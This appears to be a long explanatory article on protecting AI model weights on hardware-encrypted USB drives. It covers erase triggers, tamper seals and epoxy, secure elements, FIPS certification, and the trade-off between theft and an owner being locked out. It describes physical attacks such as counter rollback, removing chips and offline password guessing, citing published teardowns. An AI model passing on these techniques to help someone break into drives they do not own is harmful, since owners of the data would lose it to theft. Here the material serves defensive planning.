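The wrong-password trigger is the simplest because a thief must power the drive to guess the password. An erase password is for an owner under pressure. The one on Kingston's D500S wipes the keys, deletes all the data and resets the drive. The owner needs to enter it only once, or can give it to the attackers as the real password. Using it may provoke violence, as entering wrong passwords on purpose may, especially if the owner can also open another copy of the weights.

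A battery allows a drive to respond when someone opens the case. The drive can keep its key in memory that goes blank without power, so breaking the circuit destroys the key. Skorobogatov found batteries in some of the encrypted sticks he took apart, but none of the sticks used them this way.

Management software can send a remote erase command to some encrypted drives, but the command arrives only if the thief plugs the drive into a computer with an internet connection. The owner may also be unable to confirm that the erasure worked. The University of Tennessee Health Science Center (UTHSC) classifies the remote erasure of a phone as only a "clear" and warns that nobody can verify it.

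The owner can avoid this problem by keeping the key off the drive. SNIA (2024), a storage industry trade association, described drives that receive their keys from a separate appliance and keep them only while powered. If a thief takes such a drive, the owner can delete the key from the appliance without reaching the drive. But legitimate users also need the appliance every time they power up the drive, which complicates delivery to an isolated network.

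An expiry date could suit a short delivery, such as one that should take a week or less. It is a poor choice for an archive because a forgotten timer could destroy weights the owner meant to keep for decades.

### What cutting the power achieves

A thief who expects an erasure can save much of the data by cutting the power during an overwrite or a block erase. SNIA explains that a drive that follows the standard procedure can't be read or written until the erasure succeeds, so plugging it back in may not help the thief. But the thief can remove the memory chips and read whatever is left. The drive should therefore destroy its encryption key before it starts erasing the weights.

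Destroying a key is much harder to interrupt because it takes so little time. A carefully designed drive also records that erasure has begun before it deletes anything, so that it can finish erasing when the power returns. A thief who cut the power at the right moment and then read the chips would usually get only the encrypted data key, and would still have to guess the password.

A thief's simplest way to prevent an erasure is never to switch the drive on. Taking the unplugged drive to a laboratory will not trigger anything unless the drive has a battery and a sensor. Otherwise, the encryption and the case have to protect the data.

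### Copies made before the erasure

Whether erasure defeats an earlier copy depends on what the thief copied.

| What the thief copied | Can the thief read the weights after the drive erases its key? |
|---|---|
| The encrypted weights only | No, if no other copy of the key exists |
| The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key | Yes, if the thief can find or guess the password |
| The same, but decryption also needs a secret inside a chip, which the drive has erased | No, unless the thief got that secret first |
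| The decrypted weights | Yes |

With software encryption, a copy of the whole drive normally includes both the weights and the encrypted data key, and nothing done to the original drive afterwards protects that copy.

A thief may be able to undo the erasure. The rollback that Skorobogatov used to reset attempt counts should also restore a deleted key if the drive stored it in the same flash chip as the counter, but it would not restore a key erased from a secure element.

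Self-destruction therefore helps most when the password is short, the key is in a hardened chip and the thief has to enter guesses on the drive itself. It adds much less to a random 80-bit password, which nobody could guess even offline. It still has some value, because a password that leaks years later will not open the erased drive, and nobody can force the owner to unlock it. But the thief can still try to get the weights from the company's servers, backups or staff.

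### False alarms and legal risk

Automatic erasure can destroy the owner's data even when no one is trying to steal it. A colleague may keep trying the wrong PIN, a battery may run down, or a faulty clock may jump past the expiry date. An owner who opens an archive after several years may enter the erase password instead of the real one, particularly if both are written on the same sheet of paper. A saboteur can also easily destroy the weights by triggering the erasure, because entering ten wrong PINs takes only a minute or two. If a second copy of the weights is kept elsewhere, the owner can restore them after any of these events.

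Erasing a drive can also be a crime if the authorities want what is on it. In the United States, destroying a record to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and destroying property to prevent a lawful seizure can bring up to five. An owner who gives border officials the erase password instead of the real one could face prosecution even if the drive contained nothing illegal. A courier who has no password can't be tempted to do this.

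Companies must also usually preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit. Model weights could be evidence, for example in a copyright dispute over training data. If an expiry timer then erases the only copy, a court may penalise the company, and the penalty is likely to be harsher if the company let the timer run on purpose. Before erasing anything, the company should ask its lawyers whether it must keep the weights, and switch off any timers if so. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that US federal agencies may destroy federal records only by the procedures set out in law.

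## What do tamper-resistant cases and chips add?

A hardened case slows a thief who wants to reach the memory chips, but a capable laboratory can usually open it. A secure element, a small chip that guards keys and counters, adds much more protection because copying or restoring the rest of the drive's memory does not change what is inside the chip. Few drives have one, and when Sergei Skorobogatov took apart 24 encrypted USB sticks in 2021, he found secure elements in six. Eight of the 18 without one had the same level of US government certificate as the best-protected sticks.

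### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened a device. Kingston's D500S stick has a metal case that should show marks if anyone forces it open. The *IronKey D500S Series USB Flash Drive FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* tells the owner to inspect the case before every use, and not to use the stick if it shows signs of tampering. This helps against someone who copies or alters the drive and puts it back, but not against a thief who keeps it.

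Tamper resistance makes a device hard to open, or its secrets hard to reach. The IronKey S1000, an older USB stick, has a metal case, a circuit board buried in epoxy resin, and a secure element that holds the keys.

Tamper response erases the secrets when sensors detect an intrusion. Card-payment terminals commonly work this way. If someone opens the case, a switch or a broken wire triggers the erasure, and a battery keeps the sensors working while the terminal is unplugged.

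### How far to trust a seal

An owner can add tamper evidence to any drive with a seal, such as a sticker across the joint of the case or a numbered plastic bag. To defeat the seal, an attacker has to remove it and put it back without leaving a trace, or fit a convincing copy. Security testers have defeated many commercial seals, often in minutes and with simple tools, so an intact seal is only weak evidence that nobody has opened the case.

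A random pattern is harder to copy than a printed label. The owner can paint glitter varnish over the case's joint, photograph the pattern, and check it against the photograph later. Like the fingerprint of a weights file, the photograph has to travel separately from the drive so that someone who tampers with the drive can't replace both.

Seals also get damaged in ordinary handling, which causes false alarms. Suppose that attackers tamper with 10 of every 10,000 deliveries and damaged seals expose eight of these, while 2% of the untouched deliveries also arrive with a damaged seal. The recipient then sees about 208 damaged seals, and only eight of them, or about 4%, are due to tampering. After dozens of false alarms, staff may stop taking damaged seals seriously.

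The owner should therefore decide in advance what to do about a damaged seal. The cautious response is to leave the drive unplugged, get the weights from another copy, and assume that someone now has the encrypted data. This is practical only if another copy exists.

### What epoxy adds

Epoxy is a liquid resin that sets hard. The manufacturer pours it over the circuit board so that nobody can see the chips or touch their connections. A thief has to remove the epoxy without destroying the memory chip underneath.

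Skorobogatov removed it with heat, chemicals and hand tools, after cutting through metal cases with inexpensive engraving tools. He damaged some components of an IronKey D300 in the process. A thief could lose the weights for good by damaging the memory chip in the same way, but could first practise on identical sticks from a shop.

With epoxy, an attack takes longer, carries more risk and requires some skill. Epoxy also makes it hard to open the drive and return it without the owner noticing. It does not protect the data on a memory chip that a thief has removed intact.

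### Sensor meshes and battery-backed keys

A sensor mesh is a layer of fine conducting tracks that covers a chip or surrounds a circuit board. A monitoring circuit checks the tracks continuously and erases the key if drilling or cutting breaks a track or connects two that should be separate. An attacker has to get between the tracks, bridge them before cutting, or disable the monitoring circuit.

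The key is usually kept in battery-powered memory that goes blank without power. To get the key, an attacker has to reach this memory while keeping it powered, or slow the loss of its contents. Extreme cold can slow the loss, so some devices also have a temperature sensor that triggers erasure.

The battery is a serious drawback for an archive. A common coin cell stores about 220 milliampere-hours, so a circuit that draws 5 microamperes would empty it in about five years. When the battery runs out, the key disappears just as it would in an attack. An owner who wants to keep weights for decades would have to replace each battery before it runs out, without triggering the sensors.

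The batteries in the keypad sticks that Skorobogatov opened were there only so the owner could enter the PIN before plugging the stick in. When he took the battery out of a Kingston DataTraveler 2000 and replaced it a few hours later, the PIN still worked and the count of wrong attempts was unchanged.

### Enclosures that need no battery

Researchers have designed enclosures that can detect being opened without needing a battery, by making the enclosure part of the key. They wrap the circuit board in a foil with many crossing tracks. Small manufacturing variations give each foil a unique set of electrical properties that nobody can deliberately reproduce. Engineers call such a foil a physical unclonable function.

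Each time the device starts up, it measures the foil and calculates the key from the measurements. It never stores the key, so there is nothing to erase while the power is off. If someone has drilled through the foil, the measurements change and the device can't calculate the key. An attacker would have to make a hole too small to affect the measurements, or wait until the device is running, when the key is in its working memory, so the device still has to monitor the foil while it is on.

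However, the measurements also change a little with temperature, humidity and age. The device has to correct for these changes, and the more it tolerates, the more damage an attacker can do unnoticed. If it tolerates too little, an old foil could lock out the rightful owner. Until someone has tested such foils over many years, the design is more attractive for a week-long delivery than for an archive.

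### What a secure element adds

In the sticks with a secure element, that chip sends the data key to the main controller over an encrypted connection so that nobody can record the key on the way.

The thief has to attack the secure element itself. They could open its package and read the memory cells, use a laser to cause an error in the chip, or work out a key from small changes in its power consumption. The chip's designers try to block all of these attacks. For example, the secure elements that Skorobogatov examined had a sensor mesh as their top layer, which an attacker would need specialised equipment for modifying chips to bypass.

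He did see possible ways to attack these chips. The permanent program code of some was visible under an ordinary microscope, and an electron microscope could distinguish the stored 1s and 0s in one of them. The chips also had what looked like a test connection left over from the factory. He suspected that someone who understood it could use it to read the whole memory, but he did not try.

Even so, a secure element is well worth having if the PIN is short and the weights depend on the attempt limit.

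### Inside nine IronKeys

IronKey was a natural brand to examine because it advertised its flash drive as the world's most secure. It had developed the first model with a $1.4 million grant from the US government and $6 million from investors. Skorobogatov took apart 26 USB devices: nine IronKey models, 15 encrypted sticks from other brands and two cryptocurrency wallets.

| IronKey model | Year | Epoxy | Secure element | FIPS 140-2 certificate | Counter rollback |
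|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 2007 | Yes | Yes | Level 2 | Not tested |
| D2, second version | 2008 | Yes | Yes | Level 2 | Not tested |
| S200 | 2009 | Yes | Yes | Level 3 | Not tested |
| F150 | 2011 | No | No | Level 3 | Worked |
| D250 | 2013 | Yes | Yes | Level 3 | Not tested |
| D80 | 2014 | Yes | No | None | Worked |
| S1000 | 2015 | Yes | Yes | Level 3 | Not tested |
| D300 | 2016 | Yes | No | Level 3 | Very likely |
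| D300S | 2018 | Yes | No | Level 3 | Very likely |

A drive's certificate level is a poor guide to how it is built. The two oldest models have secure elements but only Level 2 certificates, while the F150 has a Level 3 certificate despite having a plastic case, no epoxy and no secure element.

The paper says that four IronKey models were vulnerable to counter rollback, which resets the count of wrong passwords by restoring an old copy of the memory. A slide from Skorobogatov's talk says three, probably because it counts the D300 and D300S as one model, since they have the same circuit board. The paper's comparison table supports four, because the F150, D80, D300 and D300S are the only IronKeys without a secure element.

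Skorobogatov carried out the attack on only two of the four, the F150 and the D80. For the other two he relied on a test of Kingston's DataTraveler 4000 G2, which had the same version of the circuit board. After eight wrong passwords, he restored the contents of its memory chip and again had ten attempts.

The brand's history helps to explain the differences. The original company put a secure element in its sticks. Imation, a storage company, bought the hardware business in 2011 and sold some models with the chip and some without. Kingston took over in 2016, and the first IronKey it released seems to have been largely its own DataTraveler under a new name. The photographs in the two sticks' certification documents are identical. An owner who assumed from the early models that every IronKey had a secure element would have been wrong about some later ones.

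The paper also repeats a magazine's statement that NATO had approved the D300 for Top Secret use. Kingston announced approval only for NATO Restricted, the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels.

### Inside the other 15 sticks

| Brand | Models opened | With epoxy | With a secure element | With a Level 3 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston DataTraveler | 6 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| iStorage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
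| Integral | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DataLocker | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MXI Security | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SafeXS | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the sticks examined, only iStorage's datAshur Pro2 had a secure element. Four others, from Integral, DataLocker and SafeXS, had an empty space on the circuit board where a secure chip could have gone. DataLocker's Sentry, which had a Level 2 certificate, contained black paint that looked like epoxy. Seven sticks had real epoxy, but none was completely encased in it.

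Several of the plastic cases were held together only by clips, and Skorobogatov opened them with a knife and a flat screwdriver. A case like this gives little evidence of tampering, because someone could probably close it again without leaving obvious marks.

### What the teardown did not test

In this feasibility study, Skorobogatov identified the chips and saw possible ways to attack them, but he did not recover a password, a data key or any user's data from the sticks with secure elements. He believed that modern methods could defeat those chips too, and a company later claimed to have opened an IronKey that had one.

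He also did not work out how the weaker sticks encrypted their keys, so he could not say whether they allowed offline guessing. He showed that a thief could get more guesses at the password, but not that the thief would guess it. Based on their components, he judged most of the 15 other sticks potentially vulnerable, but he tested rollback on only one of them.

Buying and examining one or two of each stick is a good way to find design flaws, since every stick with the same design has them. The study is less useful as a survey of what is on sale now, because only two of the nine IronKeys, the S1000 and the D300S, were still on the market when he gave his talk in October 2021.

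### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's current standard for hardware and software that protect data with cryptography. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) sets out its scope and four levels, and takes the detailed requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. In outline, the levels differ as follows:

| Level | Physical protection | Who can unlock it |
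|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-quality parts | No login required |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a case that hides the inside | Anyone who can log in to an authorised role, such as administrator |
| 3 | A strong case or hard filling. Opening a removable cover must erase the secrets | A specific person with their own login |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device that detect an intrusion from any direction and trigger erasure | A specific person with at least two forms of proof |

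Level 3 also requires some protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to make chips malfunction. The manufacturer can either build in sensors or have the device tested at the extremes, but Level 4 requires sensors.

A drive with no removable cover can meet Level 3 without tamper response. Level 3 does not require a secure element either, so all the Level 3 sticks in the teardown could have met the standard in force at the time.

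Some packaging instead cites FIPS 197, which covers only the AES encryption method, not how well the stick protects its keys. Three of the sticks in the teardown had only this certificate.

### What Level 3 testing involved for the D500S

NIST's *Certificate #5029* (2025) validates Kingston's D500S at Level 3 until June 2030. The laboratory tested the hardness of the case and epoxy at −20 °C and 85 °C, the lowest and highest storage temperatures Kingston allows. These temperatures are relevant to a drive left in a hot car, but less so to an attack because, according to Skorobogatov, epoxy quickly loses its strength above about 150 °C.

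The laboratory also exposed the stick to more extreme conditions while it was running:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| −100 °C | Continued to work normally |
| 122 °C | Undefined failure |
| 3.2 volts | Shut down |
| 10.1 volts | Undefined failure |

The stick normally runs at 5 volts. An undefined failure is acceptable under the testing rules, which cover whether the stick stays secure, not whether it survives. The failures show that rough treatment could destroy an owner's only copy of the weights.

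The biggest change in FIPS 140-3 was adding requirements on non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker takes measurements from outside a working device, for example of its power consumption. But the D500S certificate marks this part as not applicable, and Kingston states that the stick has no protection against such attacks, so its certification under the new standard gives no assurance against them.

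Kingston also states that any attempt to remove the D500S's epoxy will make the stick unusable. This claim calls for some caution, because the DataTraveler 4000 G2 still worked after Skorobogatov removed its epoxy and soldered its memory chip back on. The D500S may well have tougher epoxy. Even so, breaking the stick would prevent only attacks that need a working stick, such as counter rollback. A thief could still read the memory chip if it survived.

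### What a certificate is worth

Skorobogatov concluded that a Level 3 certificate does not guarantee hardware security. NIST likewise states in its standard that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". The standard's stated aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and its examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. A laboratory attack that would cost far more than a drive of payroll records is worth could still be worthwhile for weights that cost $100 million to produce. The standard also covers only unclassified information, so it is not aimed at the state agencies in RAND's top two classes of attacker.

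A certificate is still valuable because it gives some assurance about parts of the design that an owner cannot inspect. For example, if a drive's random number generator were faulty, its data key might be easy to guess, and the owner could not tell from the drive's behaviour. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that an independent, accredited laboratory tests each product against a fixed set of requirements, and that government reviewers then check the results. The documents for the D500S record tests of its random number source, its encryption and its method of erasing keys. US federal agencies treat data protected by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted.

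The D500S certificate applies only to firmware version 3.06, and it does not rule out flaws that the tests were not designed to find. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists several such flaws in validated products, including ROCA, which made some secret keys far easier to calculate. Another, EUCLEAK, let an attacker recover a key even from secure elements by measuring the chips' electromagnetic emissions, a kind of attack that the D500S certificate does not cover.

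Secure elements often have a separate certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating how carefully the manufacturer designed and tested a product's security functions. Skorobogatov recommends a rating of at least EAL4 for the chip that holds the key, and all six secure elements in his study had EAL4+ or EAL5+. An owner choosing a drive can learn more from a named secure element with such a rating than from "Level 3" alone.

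### The end of FIPS 140-2 certificates

FIPS 140-2, the standard behind most of the certificates in the teardown, has been replaced. After 21 September 2026, NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. Federal agencies can keep using these products in existing systems but should not buy them for new ones. NIST's *Certificate #2731*, which covers the IronKey D300, is on this list, and the same rule applies to the datAshur Pro 3.0's FIPS 140-2 certificate.

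The move does not mean that anyone found a flaw in these products, and it did not make the datAshur any less secure. The rollback attack was not the reason NIST retired the D300's certificate.

Replacements have been slow to arrive. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that approves cloud services, counted more than 500 products in the queue for FIPS 140-3 in July. *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), a list saved by the certificate-tracking site sec-certs, shows three groups of Apricorn products still in testing in March, one of them since November 2024. Kingston has been quicker. According to FutureFive New Zealand's *Kingston gains FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for IronKey USBs* (2026), the company said in January 2026 that it was the first supplier with three encrypted USB models certified to Level 3 of the new standard: the D500S and two versions of the Keypad 200.

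### Is the D500S better protected than the D300?

The new certificate does not show whether the D500S resists the attack that very likely works on the D300. Kingston advertises a "Secure Microprocessor" that manages all encryption and password checks. The security policy identifies the processor as a PS2251-15, the same part number that Skorobogatov found in the D300, and lists no separate secure element. The D500S stores its encrypted data keys in an eMMC flash chip, and the D300 probably does too.

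Skorobogatov found that the D300's processor had no rewritable permanent memory, so the stick had to keep its count of wrong passwords in the flash chip. If the D500S has the same processor, its counter must be there too. But Kingston may have prevented rollback by switching on the eMMC chip's replay-protected area, which the older stick left unused. A shared part number therefore doesn't prove that the D500S has the same weakness, but it is a reason to ask Kingston how it protects the counter.

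The D500S relies heavily on its attempt limit. It derives the wrapping key from the password with PBKDF2, apparently using only 1,024 iterations, and Kingston justifies this low number partly by the ten-attempt limit. That justification fails if a thief can reset the count or guess passwords on a copy.

Kingston estimates that an eight-character password, the shortest the stick accepts, has about 2⁴⁵ possibilities if chosen at random. At 14.8 million guesses a second, the rate SySS reached on the Verbatim drive, a thief would find it in about two weeks on average. This assumes that the thief could copy the encrypted data key and that the calculation used no secret hidden in the processor, neither of which anyone has shown for the D500S. Even if both assumptions hold, an owner can easily prevent this attack by choosing a longer password, since the stick accepts up to 136 characters. Seven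 randomly chosen words, with a capital letter and a digit added to satisfy the stick's rules, would take far longer than the age of the universe to guess at the same rate.

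## When does the attempt limit threaten the owner more than the thief?

Stefan Thomas, a programmer in San Francisco, owns an IronKey stick that holds the key to 7,002 bitcoin. He has lost the password and used eight of his ten attempts, so two more mistakes would permanently lock him out of the bitcoin. An attempt limit locks out a forgetful owner just as it does a thief. If the PIN is random and the owner has no other copy, the owner is far more likely to lose the data to the limit than a thief is to get past it.

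### Two guesses left

Thomas received the bitcoin in 2011 as a reward for making an animated video about the currency, according to a New York Times story that the NZ Herald carried in January 2021. He lost the paper on which he had written the password, then tried eight of his most commonly used passwords. Early IronKeys destroy their data key after ten consecutive wrong passwords, as Skorobogatov explains.

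The bitcoin were worth about $220 million when the story appeared. On 5 December 2026 they were worth about $316 million, based on the price of $45,158 in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Rebounds Above $44,000 After Briefly Falling Below the Level* (2026).

TechRadar's *IronKey maker couldn't liberate this locked $260m Bitcoin wallet* reported that Kingston, which now owns the brand, had no way to unlock the stick. GetUSB.info's *IronKey USB Flash Drive* reported that IronKey offered companies a management service that might have made recovery possible, but Thomas had not used it. He put the stick in a secure facility in case someone found a new way to recover the password. It was sensible to stop after eight attempts, because the key still exists and a later method might reach it.

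### Unciphered's claim

In October 2023, Unciphered, a Seattle company that recovers lost cryptocurrency, announced that it could open sticks like this one. Its *Project: EVEREST - Cracking the IronKey* claims an attack on every IronKey built around the AT98 security chip. In most configurations, the attack allows offline guessing. The company said it had repeated the attack thousands of times on dozens of devices without failure. The security company Bitdefender identified the model as the IronKey S200, one of the sticks in which Skorobogatov found a secure element.

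Unciphered's *An Open Letter To Stefan Thomas* describes a demonstration for a WIRED reporter and another visitor. The visitors set up and locked a handful of IronKeys, then handed them over. Unciphered opened one before the second visitor's flight home landed, and another shortly afterwards.

This is fairly good evidence that someone can get past the limit on this model, although the account is the company's own and leaves out the method. It is weaker evidence that Unciphered could recover Thomas's bitcoin. Unciphered would still have to guess the password offline, and the letter doesn't say how strong the visitors' passwords were. Thomas's first eight guesses suggest that he expected a variation on a password he used elsewhere. A computer would have a good chance of finding such a variation, but unlimited guesses would not help if the password was long and random.

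Thomas turned the offer down. Protos' *Unciphered CEO still hopeful for chance to unlock $230M in bitcoin* reported that he already had informal agreements with two other teams. Unciphered's chief executive said those teams had done little or no work. Thomas told Protos he would not comment publicly until the recovery was finished. In late August 2026, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's *أغلق حسابه ويئس من أمواله.. ثم عادت إليه ثروة بالملايين* still reported that he had two attempts left, but it quoted no new statement from him.

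If Unciphered's claim is right, the attempt limit on this stick has locked out its owner for years but would not stop a thief who had the company's method.

### A simple model of the two risks

Let t be the chance that someone steals the drive in a given year. The thief then has n tries at a PIN picked at random from N possibilities. Let f be the yearly chance that the owner needs the drive and cannot produce the PIN within n tries. The two yearly risks are:

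Theft of the weights: t × n/N

Lockout: f

Suppose t is 1% and the owner also has a 1% chance of forgetting the PIN completely, with no written copy and no other way in.

| Yearly risk | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Thief opens a drive with a random six-digit PIN | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Thief opens a drive with a random eight-digit PIN | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
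| Owner has forgotten the PIN | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With a six-digit PIN and a limit of ten attempts, lockout is 100,000 times as likely as a successful theft. Over 20 years, the owner has an 18% chance of losing the weights, while the chance of a successful theft is about one in 500,000.

The last row also shows the weakness of simply raising the limit. Someone who has no idea of the PIN gains almost nothing from 90 more guesses. A higher limit helps only an owner who would find the PIN between the 11th guess and the 100th, for example by trying variations on a half-remembered number. If one forgetful owner in ten would do so, the higher limit has a one in 1,000 chance each year of preventing a lockout. It adds nine in 10 million to the thief's chance, so it is still about 1,100 times more likely to rescue the owner than to help a thief.

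### Typing errors

An owner who knows the password can still mistype it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of an error, the chance of ten errors in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion.

Measured error rates are close to this assumption. Chatterjee, Athalye and colleagues (2016), in *pASSWORD tYPOS and How to Correct Them Securely*, paid thousands of online workers to type passwords from a leaked list. The workers mistyped 4.5% of 97,632 entries. In a smaller test on touchscreens, the error rate was 9.0%. Even at 9%, the chance of ten independent errors in a row is about 1 in 29 billion.

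The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. Many workers in the study left caps lock on for a whole run of passwords, and the researchers adjusted the data for this before calculating the 4.5%. An owner with caps lock on, a foreign keyboard layout or a faulty key on the drive could make the same mistake ten times. A handwritten password can also cause repeated errors. Some of the workers confused the letter l with the number 1, and an owner who misreads an old note may misread it every time.

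Suppose such a problem affects one unlocking in 1,000, and the owner fails to notice it within ten tries in one of every 100 such cases. The chance of lockout is then one in 100,000 per unlocking, which is far below the 1% risk of forgetting but about 100 million times the chance from independent errors. The owner can reduce this risk by stopping after two or three failures and typing something harmless into a text editor to check the keyboard.

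Better design also reduces entry errors. When Dropbox added a caps-lock warning to its login page, caps-lock errors fell by about 75%. Chatterjee and colleagues proposed letting the software correct a few common mistakes, such as reversed capitals. If a drive tested three corrections of each entry before counting a failure, a thief would get at most four guesses per attempt. With a random password, this would at most quadruple the thief's very small chance of guessing it.

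### Forgetting

Forgetting is more dangerous than mistyping because it makes all the attempts fail together. Evidence from websites and workplaces suggests that login failures cluster. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites a finding by Brostoff and Sasse that a limit of three attempts unfairly locked out 31% of users. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of error, three errors in a row would occur in only one login in 8,000. Users would each have to log in about 3,000 times before the limit had locked out 31% of them, so typing slips alone are an unlikely explanation.

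In *Ten Strikes and You're Out* (2003), Brostoff and Sasse argued for reconsidering the three-attempt rule. *You Have Three Tries Before Lockout*, a later simulation of how employees and attackers behave, also found that three attempts might be too strict.

Some attempts fail because people mix up their passwords. *DALock* (2020), a study of limits on password guessing, draws on earlier measurements in which about 7.5% of login attempts were mistakes and at least 68% of those were probably typing errors. It simulates the rest by giving each user five other passwords that they might enter by mistake. Someone who knows that the right password is one of six, but not which, has a 50% chance of finding it in three tries. With ten tries, they can test all six and have four left for typing errors. This is a good reason to allow ten attempts rather than three, but it gives little reason to allow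 100.

*DALock* leaves out users who have completely forgotten their password, because they need a reset whatever the limit is. That is reasonable for a website, which can send a reset link. An encrypted drive without a recovery route offers no such reset, so these users matter most there.

*Long Passphrases* (Bonk, Parish and colleagues, 2021) observed forgetting directly by asking 40 people to create a passphrase of at least seven words and log in with it on three later occasions, the last 39 or 40 days after the start. Of the 31 who took part in the final session, 20 had never failed to log in, while three had failed more than ten times in total. Such a split would be very unlikely if failures were spread evenly.

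Most of these failures were probably not minor slips, because the system ignored capitals and punctuation and allowed about one wrong character in every eight. Some people remembered the words but changed their order, and others could not recall the unrelated words they had chosen. The failures may not have been consecutive, so the study does not show how many people a ten-attempt drive would have locked out. But six of the 39 participants whose results counted reset their passphrase at least once, which they could not have done on a drive without a recovery route.

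Long gaps make forgetting worse. Bonk and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned a random code with 56 bits of entropy through repeated logins. After training, 94% could recall it, but after a two-week break only 59% could. Someone who opens an archive once every few years should expect to forget a random password, so the assumed 1% a year is far too low for an owner who relies on memory. That rate is more realistic for an owner who keeps a written copy and might lose it, as Thomas did.

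Bitcoin gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem. The New York Times story cites an estimate by the data firm Chainalysis that around 20% of all bitcoin were in lost or otherwise stranded wallets. That figure probably overstates the risk for valuable weights, because many early owners had little reason to look after coins that were then almost worthless.

### Deliberate lockout

The risk model needs a third term for sabotage by someone who deliberately enters wrong passwords to erase the drive. This risk does not depend on password strength. If someone does this to one in 1,000 such archives each year, the yearly risk is 10,000 times the thief's chance of guessing a six-digit PIN.

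Raising the limit from 10 wrong guesses to 100 would increase the time needed to reach it from a minute or two to perhaps a quarter of an hour. If a stick takes its password from the computer, malware could presumably submit the wrong guesses while the stick was plugged in. A keypad drive avoids this risk.

A saboteur with the drive could also smash it or throw it away, so the attempt limit does not create the danger, but it does make sabotage harder to notice. The drive looks undamaged afterwards, and the owner of an archive may not find out for years. An employee can also claim to have forgotten the PIN, which is hard to disprove.

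Colleagues can do the same damage by accident. Gabriel Abed, an entrepreneur from Barbados, lost around 800 bitcoin in 2011 when a colleague reformatted the laptop that held the keys, according to the New York Times story. An attempt limit would not have prevented the loss, because the colleague didn't need a password to reformat the laptop.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Thief guessing on the drive | Forgetful owner | Saboteur |
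|---|---|---|---|
| Longer random password | Much smaller chance | Greater risk, unless a written copy exists | No effect |
| Growing delays instead of erasure | Can guess for years, but slowly | Can keep trying | Cannot erase the drive by guessing |
| Administrator recovery | About twice the chance, if both PINs are equally strong | Can get back in if the second PIN survives | No effect if wrong administrator PINs erase the drive |
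| 100 attempts instead of 10 | Ten times the chance | Helps only with a half-remembered password | Takes ten times as long |

A longer random password is the only one of these remedies that also protects against offline guessing, but it is the hardest to remember. Bonk and colleagues identified unrelated words, which make a passphrase strong, as one cause of failure. In the same study, 15 of 39 people stored their passphrase somewhere, even though they had designed it to be memorable. The owner should therefore plan from the start to rely on a written copy and protect it as carefully as the password itself.

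Growing delays work well with a long password. A thief limited to one guess an hour gets 8,760 guesses a year. That gives nearly a 1% chance each year of finding a random six-digit PIN, which is far worse protection than erasing the drive after ten tries. Against a random 12-digit PIN, a thousand years of hourly guessing would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of success. That is slightly safer than allowing ten tries at a six-digit PIN, and the drive never erases anything. Under the same rule, Thomas could have made more than 50,000 guesses since the newspaper story appeared.

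Software encryption without an attempt limit allows even more mistakes. Suppose an owner's passphrase has seven words from a list of 7,776, and the owner has one word wrong but doesn't know which. A computer making one guess a second could try all 7 × 7,776, or 54,432, possibilities in about 15 hours. On a drive that allows ten attempts, the owner would have about one chance in 5,400 of unlocking it. A thief who knew none of the words would gain almost nothing from the missing limit.

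Unlimited guesses don't guarantee recovery, though, and a surviving backup can matter more. Brad Yasar, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, told the New York Times that he had spent hundreds of hours trying to get into bitcoin wallets on his old desktop computers, without success. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin trader recovers $400,000 using Claude AI after losing wallet password* describes a 2026 case in which the owner had changed a wallet file's password and forgotten the new one. With help from Anthropic's Claude, he tried 3.5 trillion passwords, but he finally got in by using a backup made before the change and an old password he had found in a college notebook. Claude located the backup and fixed an error in how the recovery software combined the passwords with another key.

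Administrator recovery, as on Kingston's KP200, is the most practical remedy for a company. If the company has a 1% yearly chance of losing each of the two PINs and the losses are independent, its yearly chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. Keeping both PINs on the same sheet of paper raises that chance back to 1%, because a single fire or clear-out can destroy both.

### Weighing a leak against a loss

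A leak is permanent, and much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in how the owner protected the drive. Losing the last copy mainly hurts the owner, who can train a replacement but will never get exactly the same model again. A developer that has promised to preserve its retired models would also break that promise.

With ten attempts, a random six-digit PIN, and a 1% chance each of theft and of the owner forgetting the PIN, a leak would have to be 100,000 times as harmful as a lockout for the expected harms to be equal. If losing the weights would cost the owner $100 million, the leak would have to do $10 trillion of damage. Few people would put the damage from leaking one of today's models that high, though the figure is not absurd for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

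An owner who considers only the company's own losses will tend to accept too much risk of a leak. This is a reason to first try remedies that make lockout less likely without helping a thief, such as a well-protected written copy of the password, and to raise the attempt limit only if those are not enough.

### Which assumptions would reverse the result

A higher chance of theft alone cannot reverse this result. Even if a thief were certain to take the drive every year, ten guesses at a random six-digit PIN would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, while the owner would still have a 1 in 100 chance of forgetting it.

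The risk of theft can be much higher if a person chose the PIN. Suppose a thief who has researched the owner has a one in 20 chance of guessing the PIN within ten tries, which is slightly below the estimated success rate for a wallet thief who knows the victim's date of birth. The yearly risk of theft rises from one in 10 million to one in 2,000. At that risk, a leak has to be only 20 times as harmful as a lockout to matter as much, which means $2 billion of harm in the example above.

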